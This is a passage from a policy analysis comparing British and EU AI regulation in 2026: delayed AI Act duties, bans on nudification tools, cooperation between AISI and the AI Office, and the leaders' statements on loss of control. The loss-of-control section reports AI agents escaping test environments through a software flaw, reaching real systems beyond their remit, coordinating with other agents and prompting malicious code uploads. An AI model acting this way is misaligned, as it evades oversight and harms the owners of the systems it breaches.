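The EU amended its own rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It set new dates:

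| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators gave mainly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them, so starting on time would have cost companies more than legislators had expected. Legislators said they were not reducing the level of protection. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) put the economic case first, describing the proposal as part of an agenda to "boost Europe's competitiveness".

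Late standards can explain a delay, but not everything in the package. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Companies that decide a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk must still register it, but they publish less about it. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to AI in industrial machinery, which the EU's machinery rules cover instead.

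European Digital Rights, Amnesty International and seven other groups attacked all of this in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), calling it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". They were especially worried about three consequences:

- The delay rewards companies for selling early. If a company launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without meeting the new duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. The AI Act already had this exemption, but companies now have sixteen more months to qualify for it.
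- Machinery law is about physical safety. It may not deal with an AI system that monitors warehouse workers or sets their pace unfairly.
- Industry has learned that it can reopen a law between its adoption and its start date.

In response to the argument about standards, the groups said the Commission should have published guidance and helped national authorities prepare. This is reasonable, although by mid-2026 it was too late to do either before August. Whether their worry about machinery is justified depends on how the Commission writes comparable requirements for AI into the machinery rules, which it must do by August 2028.

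Legislators kept some protections for rights. Some users of high-risk systems must still assess the effects on fundamental rights, and legislators rejected the Commission's plan to abolish registration for companies that exempt themselves. They also let more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Supporters of this last change appealed to equality, while EDRi objected on privacy grounds that it could make the use of such data routine.

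The AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots started on schedule on 2 August 2026, along with a requirement to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

In practice, the delay temporarily brings the EU closer to Britain. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by an AI tool in Paris will have to rely mostly on data protection and equality law, much like an applicant in London. Unlike British law, EU law sets a date when that should change. If the EU postpones the duties again, it will have a much harder time arguing that it is only waiting for standards.

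### How Britain and the EU came to ban the same tools

"Nudification" tools alter an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears naked. They became a political problem in Britain and the EU in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people.

British and EU regulators faced similar gaps in their powers. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, and its data protection regulator both investigated X, but Ofcom had no power to investigate xAI, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the EU's Digital Services Act. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that this law applies to online platforms and search engines, so it does not cover stand-alone nudification apps.

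Labour had promised in its manifesto to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament had been adding offences for years, so the British effort did not start with Grok. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), a 2023 law first banned sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and a 2025 law made it a crime to create or request such deepfakes. The 2025 offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traces the next step, a ban on the tools used to make them, to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin.

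The EU acted later and faster. The Commission had not included a ban in the Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill it.

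### How the two bans work

The British ban is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and applies in England and Wales. The EU ban adds two practices to those the AI Act prohibits. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum EU fine.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
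| Who can break it | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers such a tool | Companies that put such a system on the market, and organisations that use one to make the images |
| Private users | Separate offences of creating, requesting and sharing images | Left to each country's criminal law |
| Test for a general-purpose tool | Would a reasonable person think it is supplied for this use? | Are such images a foreseeable, repeatable result, without adequate safeguards? |
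| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison, a fine, or both | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Enforced by | Police, prosecutors and courts | The AI Office and national market regulators |

The two tests could give different results for the same product. Suppose a company sells a photo editor that people mostly use for holiday pictures, but that will also make a fake nude image of a stranger on request. The company would breach the EU ban if any ordinary user could get that result repeatedly and the company's filters were poor. In an English court, prosecutors would first have to show that a reasonable person would think the company supplied the editor for making intimate images. That is easy to show for an app with a name like "Undresser" but harder for a popular editor. If they succeeded, the company would have to prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images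 without consent, which sounds stricter than the EU's demand for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

British law is clearer for private users. The AI Act does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a colleague is subject only to his own country's criminal law. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany did not yet have a separate offence for such deepfakes, although its justice ministry was drafting one.

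The EU put images of child sexual abuse in the same package. Britain created another offence, aimed at AI models optimised to produce such images. A factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says these models had previously been legal. Section 72 of the Act, which contains the offence for England and Wales, was still not in force in July. Narayan told the human rights committee that this was the one area where the government had thought it particularly important to make developers' criminal liability explicit.

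### Crime in Britain, rights and products in the EU

British ministers present their ban on nudification tools as part of the fight against crime. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the tools under "intimate image abuse" and also covers knife crime and shop theft. It links the law to the government's target of halving violence against women and girls in a decade. The factsheet never mentions human rights. Offenders who receive at least a year in prison go on the sex offenders' register. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) counted the ban among his protections against "new social harms", alongside a social media ban for under-16s. He said in the same speech that technological change should serve human dignity, but he did not present the ban as a matter of rights.

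EU legislators also called these images sexual violence, particularly against women, but explained the ban in terms of the EU Charter, citing its articles on dignity, privacy, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child, among others. They also argued that the ban was a justified limit on free expression and the freedom to run a business.

The EU's remedy comes from product law. According to Sumsub (2026), Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, argued that police investigations after the damage is done were not enough and that the EU should remove the apps from the market. The British offence also applies to anyone who supplies a tool, even if it has not yet harmed anybody, so the two approaches differ less than her argument suggests.

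The exceptions show the difference between the British and EU frames more clearly than the bans do. The British exceptions are mostly for investigators and intermediaries: people preventing or prosecuting crime, the intelligence services, Ofcom, and internet providers that unknowingly carry the tools. The EU exceptions are mostly for people with legitimate reasons to make or use a nude image: consenting adults, medical users, and artists whose work does not realistically depict an identifiable person. A British company that served consenting adults would probably have to rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence.

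Rights groups disagreed about whether the EU's ban had the right scope. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban because sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and discourage them from taking part in public life. They also wanted legislators to protect legitimate uses. In a paper that AlgorithmWatch co-signed two months later, EDRi argued that the final wording could still affect sex workers and information about sexual health, and warned against letting a popular ban make a deregulatory package "appear rights-protective". McNamara defended the package as a way to give companies legal certainty while keeping the AI Act's structure. He said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that he was proud the Parliament had fought for the ban.

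The ban has legal force of its own and took effect a year before the delayed duties on hiring and credit, though the groups' suspicion is understandable. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that it began to apply on 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day later. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines for the ban, with comments due by 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

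## Working ties between the AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

AISI and the EU AI Office study the same four severe risks, so each could use the other's test results. They cooperate, but loosely. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the two bodies collaborate internationally on AI safety and security. Across digital policy as a whole, the briefing describes British and EU cooperation as mainly dialogue, exchange of information and updates on new rules. It mentions no agreement between AISI and the AI Office.

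The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU AI Office have no administrative arrangement, and Brexit alone doesn't explain why. The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, which signed such an arrangement with the British regulator Ofcom in May 2024. According to Niestadt, it covers joint training, expert dialogues, and studies on topics such as the protection of minors. But Ofcom and the Commission both enforce laws on online platforms, while AISI has no law to enforce.

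Most of the other links are part of larger programmes. British and EU experts develop AI standards together in CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. The AI Act relies on those bodies for much of its technical detail, so British experts have some say in how companies will comply with a law that does not bind Britain. Britain also belongs to the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, and plans to host an outpost of the EU's "AI factories" at the University of Edinburgh. These factories give researchers and companies access to supercomputers. AISI has had a partnership with Inria, France's national computer science institute, since February 2024. Some of the people who led the drafting of the EU's Code had worked at AISI.

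The UK and the EU have one formal channel on AI law, which concerns Northern Ireland. In a joint press release, they reported an "ongoing exchange of views" on what the AI Act means for the Windsor Framework. Those talks cover which rules apply to goods in Northern Ireland, not how dangerous frontier models are.

### Joint tests

AISI and the AI Office have done most of their practical work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Britain, the EU, France, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Kenya. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name as AISI had done.

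The network's first joint test was a pilot by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on working in several languages, and on whether it made things up when the answer was in a text they had given it. The main lesson was that small differences in how each team set up the model or ran the tests could change the results.

Britain and the EU then both took part in a larger exercise led by Singapore. The teams tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked them. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader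 varied with the language and the type of harm.

A third exercise, on AI agents, also included both AISI and the EU AI Office. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running AI tests and recording the results. Testers who share a tool can more easily repeat each other's tests, which matters given what the pilot found. But anyone can download Inspect, so using it does not show that an organisation agrees with AISI about much else.

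### The two EU-UK summits

Britain and the EU held their first summit since Brexit in London on 19 May 2025. The joint statement, which the UK government published in *UK-EU Summit* (2025), has 24 points on subjects from Ukraine to climate change, and none of them mentions AI.

The leaders also welcomed a much longer Common Understanding, which the UK government published the same day. It doesn't mention AI either. Its section on "new technologies" is about hydrogen, carbon capture and biomethane, and its closest reference to AI is a mention of the security of autonomous ships. It calls for regular exchanges on biological and chemical security, but as part of public health and without mentioning what AI models might contribute to an attack.

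AI did appear in a third document from the summit, the Security and Defence Partnership. *UK EU summit a new strategic partnership*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, quotes a promise to exchange views on international efforts to govern "the responsible use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in security and defence". This subject differs from the one AISI and the AI Office share, and it mostly falls outside the AI Act.

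These omissions reveal very little about how either side understood the risks of AI. The summit was mainly about repairing the damage from Brexit, and the negotiators were dealing with fish, food checks, electricity and visas. The documents do show that neither side thought AI urgent enough to add to that list.

AI was on the agenda by the second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026. *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the leaders planned to launch a "digital partnership" in 2027, which could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing, and trust services such as electronic signatures. They had not yet settled its structure or what it would do.

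The leaders gave reasons that fit both of the older accounts. In the passage that Shepherd quotes, they wanted their societies to benefit from technology, and they linked this to safeguarding "our fundamental values" and strengthening democracy. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) opens in a similar way, with the leaders describing themselves as partners "facing shared threats" who have democracy, the rule of law and human rights in common. This is normal language for a summit, and British ministers had used much the same words when they signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024.

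The leaders also promised to safeguard "regulatory autonomy", which means that both sides intend to keep their own rules in digital policy. On food and carbon trading, by contrast, Britain had accepted "dynamic alignment", which means changing its rules whenever the EU changes the corresponding ones. So even if the partnership covers AI safety, it is unlikely to bring British law closer to the AI Act.

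The digital plans were also much less developed than the rest. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate explainers on food, carbon trading and the youth exchange scheme but none on digital policy, partly because the other three had terms to explain.

Progress could be slow. Rutter's *UK-EU Reset*, an analysis for the British Foreign Policy Group, describes weeks of hard bargaining before the summit and an unresolved dispute over university fees for EU students that could sour relations well into 2027. It also reports that Prime Minister Burnham saw no new items to add to the agenda with the EU in this parliament. If he keeps to that, the digital partnership is probably the best chance of a formal link between AISI and the AI Office before the next election.

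### Agreements with other partners

Britain has found it easier to make AI agreements with other countries. Five weeks before the Brussels summit, it renewed a partnership with Canada that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute to regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to test them. The two governments will also work on compatible security standards and share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" the closest forms of cooperation, staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

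A month later Narayan signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which lists six areas for possible cooperation. In one of them, AISI and a Norwegian body called AI Norway would share good practice in security and testing, with the two countries' cybersecurity agencies involved, and exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. Other areas include computing infrastructure and the joint development of AI for defence. The statement creates no legal obligations, and the ministers committed only to "explore" collaboration.

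The Norwegian text, without its defence section, is probably a good guide to what an initial agreement with the AI Office could look like. Norway takes part in the EU's single market, so close ties to EU rules do not prevent a government from working with AISI.

The EU has its own partners on AI. EUbusiness' *EU and Singapore look to reinforce digital cooperation* refers to an administrative arrangement with Singapore on AI safety. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* reports that Japan and the EU have committed to conclude an arrangement that includes AI safety. Canada already has a digital partnership and a memorandum on AI with the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025).

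| Partners | Text | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the EU | Summit documents, May 2025 | Nothing on AI in the two main texts; exchanges on military AI in the defence partnership |
| Britain and the EU | Summit statement, November 2026 | A digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety |
| Britain and Canada | Renewed partnership, October 2026 | Exchanges between the two institutes, Five Eyes channels, common standards |
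| Britain and Norway | Statement of intent, November 2026 | Possible cooperation between AISI and AI Norway on security and testing |
| EU and Singapore | Administrative arrangement | Collaboration on AI safety |
| EU and Japan | Planned arrangement | AI research, innovation and safety |
| EU and Canada | Memorandum of understanding | Work on AI adoption, skills and talent exchanges |

Britain and the EU each made a specific AI agreement with Canada before making one with each other. Rutter compares Canada to the EU's new romantic interest and Britain to its ex. The comparison seems about right, because Britain's talks with the EU, unlike Canada's, involve old disputes.

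### Why sharing test results is difficult

AISI and the AI Office would have trouble sharing their most useful information however good their relations were. Companies voluntarily give AISI access to unreleased models, and the AI Office can fine those companies. A company that expected AISI to pass its findings to the AI Office might show AISI less, or delay access until the model was on sale.

This problem arose in practice in October 2026, when the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. AISI had recently studied similar behaviour in both companies' models and published some of its findings. The AI Office could read those, but to get the rest from AISI it would probably have needed the companies' consent, at the moment when they had most reason to refuse.

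Confidentiality rules also make it difficult for the Commission to share information with AISI. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information it collects. It may share such information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if an arrangement guarantees confidentiality. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify even if Britain and the EU agreed such an arrangement.

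National security is another obstacle. Britain can discuss AISI's unpublished work on chemical and biological weapons with Canada through the Five Eyes, but the EU is not a member, and each EU member state remains responsible for its own national security. AISI may therefore find it simpler to discuss some subjects with the French or German government than with the Commission.

A developer could get around some of these obstacles by including any written test report it has received from AISI in the model report that the Code requires, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office would then be using British test results without any agreement between the two bodies, and the developer would have no reason to feel betrayed by AISI.

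Britain and the EU have a much closer tie on personal data. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions that British data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so personal data can keep moving freely until at least December 2031, according to Niestadt. The Commission could make that judgement because Britain has a data protection law to compare with the EU's. It could hardly do the same for frontier AI while British developers have no comparable duties.

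### Shared tests and shared views

Britain's other partnerships suggest that two governments can test models in the same way and still see the dangers differently. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and Britain initially did not. The two countries still renewed their partnership three weeks later, and the Cabinet Office listed Carney's signature among recent steps "to advance global AI security". AISI also assessed a Chinese model with its American counterpart in July 2026, although the American government had spent much of the previous eighteen months arguing against the EU's kind of regulation.

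A test result doesn't settle most of how an institution frames a risk, so AISI and the AI Office could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about who should act and how. Suppose both find that Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier example, can break into seven of ten simulated office networks. AISI would tell the developer and perhaps ministers, and suggest better safeguards. The AI Office would ask whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, and might restrict the model if it had not.

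The choice of what to test reveals more about priorities, because testing takes staff and money away from other work. The network's exercises are only weak evidence of shared priorities. They involved many governments, dealt largely with how to test, and covered so many harms that almost any government could find its own concerns among them. If the AI Office assigned several of its few evaluators to join AISI in testing whether models resist being shut down, that would be much better evidence that both sides regard loss of control as a priority.

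## What British and EU leaders said about loss of control in 2026

By autumn 2026, British and EU leaders were talking about loss of control as a problem that had already begun. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. AI companies then warned that AI was speeding up their own research. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, sounded more alarmed than British ministers. By the end of November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was saying many of the same things in stronger language.

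### The summer's incidents

On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the British government's account of the incidents, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. In each case people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Across the incidents, agents did several things that their operators had not expected:

- They got round technical controls. One used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.
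- They gained access to real systems that their operators had not meant them to reach.
- They set up channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case hundreds of them over several days.
- Some tried to get people to act in the real world, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

Narayan then explained why the incidents were less frightening than they sounded. They happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately weakened, and some of the tasks were impossible. Operators had told some agents that they were in a simulation, and the agents kept acting as if they were in one after they reached the real internet. He thought that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

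He also said that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. Both claims can be true if the missing precautions were mostly the operators' responsibility, which would be a good argument for placing duties on developers, as the EU does. But the measures Narayan listed were mainly for people using AI or defending themselves against it. They included £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving agents, official advice on using agents securely, and a bill to protect essential services. He promised only to consider whether Britain's cybersecurity framework needed clearer protections for autonomous systems.

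In his one general warning, he wrote that there could be a significant risk to public safety and national security if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them. He did not mention companies using AI to build better AI.

### A new prime minister and a minister in the cabinet

Burnham had become prime minister in July and had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan made his September statement from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. Under Starmer, the technology department, DSIT, had been responsible for AISI. The Cabinet Office published Narayan's October speech jointly with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's website was out of date at the end of November and still placed the institute in DSIT.

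These changes brought AI policy closer to the prime minister, but governments create and abolish departments for many reasons, so Narayan's own words are better evidence of a new framing. In February he called the Bletchley summit an insular conversation about very long-term risks. On 12 October he told an audience at Imperial College London that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He said he wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge", and that the government took recent predictions by AI companies and their employees extremely seriously.

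Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and gave AISI as an example. The comparison partly counts against his policy, because the inspectors had a law to enforce and AISI does not. He did promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

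### What EU leaders said

Two weeks before Narayan's statement, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered loss of control one of the most serious security risks, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). She spoke on 25 August, the day after the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she said, describing it as a risk that the EU had already taken into account. She pointed to the AI Act, which makes companies assess their models continuously.

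Von der Leyen was much blunter in her State of the Union address on 16 September. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing dangers from models that improve themselves. She mentioned agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She said the Commission would invite the leading American AI companies to discuss how to "pace the frontier", which means slowing development of the most capable models.

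She justified this by citing the companies' chief executives, who had told her it was time to slow down on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had taken the opposite position the day before, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*.

Inviting companies to talks was also a mild step for the European Commission, which had been able to restrict their models since August. Its summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three AI initiatives: the talks on pacing, work with partners on testing and early warning, and support for AI in industry. Enforcing the AI Act is not among them, although von der Leyen called the Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group,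 told Soares and Jahangir that she had been unusually direct about the risks. But he thought the EU still had no credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accused her of praising guardrails while ignoring the Commission's work with industry to deregulate. His complaint was about the Digital Omnibus, which did not delay enforcement of the rules on frontier models, so his evidence is stronger on everyday harms than on loss of control.

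Von der Leyen also argued that Europe could get more value from AI than anyone else without building the frontier models itself. That may have made a slowdown easier to support, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American.

Five days later, Finland's president published the call for control of frontier models that von der Leyen had signed. In its opening lines, the leaders cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. They wanted governments to make testing mandatory and share reports of such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories, who did not initially include Britain, had thus made the summer's incidents an official argument for binding rules.

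The AI Office responded mainly by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. In the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and the two members who signed the open letter on enforcement spoke only for themselves.

At their Dublin summit on 13 November, the EU's national leaders discussed how to build a European AI industry and how to develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Their guests were Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. The choice of guests suggests that the leaders wanted to hear about both subjects. Several of them had signed the September call, so a meeting partly about industry does not show that they had stopped worrying about control.

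### AISI's letter and Burnham's evidence

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. He read parts of it aloud the next day to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. One of those chairs published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and they did not know whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement.

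In their main judgement, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors did not claim to have evidence that the techniques will fail.

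The judgement does not depend on full recursive self-improvement. Even if AI only sped up human researchers, capabilities could advance faster than safety work, unless AI sped up safety work just as much. Burnham put more emphasis on the extreme case. After reading out the first passage, he added that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI's letter, but the transcript shows they were Burnham's own. Anyone relying on the news report would credit AISI with a stronger claim than it made in the passages Burnham read out.

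In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office issued the same day, Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He told the MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody and that he expected AI to bring huge gains in health research and productivity. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a former Conservative prime minister, with setting up AISI.

Burnham's other evidence was about cyberattacks. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had probably involved AI tools. Criminals who use AI in this way still control it, so these attacks are examples of misuse rather than loss of control. Burnham treated the two as parts of one problem, as von der Leyen had in September.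 They overlap, because an escaped agent can also break into systems, but better cyber defences would not make it easier for a developer to stop its own model.

He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

### Coding the two leaders

Von der Leyen's address and Burnham's evidence are a reasonable match, because both were leaders speaking to elected representatives about the most advanced AI. Using Entman's four parts, and adding Burnham's announcement of the same day, their frames look like this:

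| | Von der Leyen, 16 September | Burnham, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Large-scale hacking, escaped agents and self-improving models | AI that builds itself without human control; AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Cause | The pace of development at the frontier, which she implied more than stated | Capabilities growing faster than oversight, as companies use AI to build AI |
| Judgement | Public authorities should heed the developers' own warnings; the benefits depend on dealing with the risks | Humans must always keep control, and elected governments should shape AI's future |
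| Remedy | The AI Act, talks with companies about pacing, joint work with partners on testing | An international agreement, independent evaluation by AISI, stronger cyber defences |

The first two rows are very similar. Neither the Commission's summary of the AI passage nor Downing Street's announcement mentioned fundamental rights, though officials could have made a rights-based case for control. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

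Von der Leyen and Burnham both talked about "guardrails", but their remedies differed. Von der Leyen was referring partly to the AI Act, which was already in force. Burnham meant something the world still lacked, and he told the committee that even people in the AI companies were worried about its absence. Those companies were, however, already subject to the AI Act in Europe. Von der Leyen also wanted to help the industry slow down, and Burnham's guardrails did not include this.

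The result also depends on which British text is coded. Narayan's statement is closer in date to von der Leyen's speech than Burnham's text is, and it frames the risk differently. Narayan described the problem as agents exceeding their instructions in tests, attributed it mainly to poor containment, and proposed mostly cybersecurity measures. On that comparison, Britain and the EU were some way apart in September. Burnham later came much closer to von der Leyen's September position on the problem and its cause, though her own view may also have changed by November.

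### The four guardrails and the Code

Burnham offered the four guardrails as a starting point for his G20 negotiations. Three of them closely resemble duties that signatories of the EU's Code already have:

| Guardrail | Nearest duties in the Code |
|---|---|
| **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Assess loss of control for every covered model, set risk tiers, and withhold or restrict a model whose risk is unacceptable |
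| **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Send the AI Office a model report, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, and publish summaries where necessary |
| **Independent verification:** outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Normally have outside evaluators test the model |
| **AI for good:** the public can trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Assess CBRN and cyber risks, and protect the model against theft; nothing about directing AI towards good uses |

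As principles for a negotiation, the guardrails lack the Code's deadlines and procedures, but they are broader in some ways. Burnham wanted developers to inform the public as well as governments, whereas under the Code most of the detail goes only to the AI Office. He also told the committee that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", which would give them a much closer view than evaluators the company picks for a particular test would get.

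The leaders leave out harmful manipulation, the fourth risk specified in the Code, except perhaps as something a bad actor might do. They also don't say who would step in if a model went wrong. The Commission could order the company to act, but a British minister could only ask it to.

The fourth guardrail is the hardest to interpret. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". Three weeks earlier, Britain had joined the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which opens with a commitment to advanced AI that is "widely available to all". A government could reconcile the two by letting everyone use a model while restricting its most dangerous abilities, but that would be difficult for models that anyone can download. Narayan had acknowledged in October that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain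 to be "an isolated island".

### The same incidents and the same companies

There is little evidence that either side copied the other. Von der Leyen named Britain and Canada as partners for work on testing, verification and early warning, but neither Narayan's September statement nor Downing Street's November announcement mentions the EU. Burnham said his intervention had come partly from conversations with other leaders, but did not name them to the committee at that point. Neither side needed the other to point out the danger of self-improving AI, since AISI was recruiting people to study it in January 2024 and the Code's drafters had included it under loss of control by 2025.

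A common shock explains the timing better. British and EU leaders cited the same kinds of incident within weeks of each other, as did the leaders of more than 20 countries in the September call. But the shock does not fully explain their conclusions. American officials had seen the same incidents, and some argued against slowing down because that could give China an advantage.

The AI companies are probably part of the explanation. Stanciuc traces the phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published four days before von der Leyen's speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". In the same essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, an idea that Burnham raised in November, two days after speaking to Amodei. Burnham may have got the idea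 elsewhere, since Brakel credits OpenAI's chief executive with a similar proposal. But Burnham said that his talks with the companies had helped prompt his intervention.

That should make readers a little cautious about both leaders' accounts. AI companies know the most about how quickly AI is improving their research, but they also have interests in how governments respond. Amodei wanted an exemption from American competition law so that companies could coordinate, and Brakel feared that governments would shield the companies from liability. At the Liaison Committee, Liam Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham could at least compare what the companies told him with AISI's assessment, and AISI's directors were less certain than he was.

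## Prospects for frontier AI law in Britain and the EU after 2026

When Burnham warned of a tipping point, Britain still had no statute on frontier AI, and his government had very little legal power over the companies that might reach it. AISI could not compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation would change that. When the White House asked American companies in September to hold new models back from AISI, British ministers could complain but had no legal means of making the companies share them.

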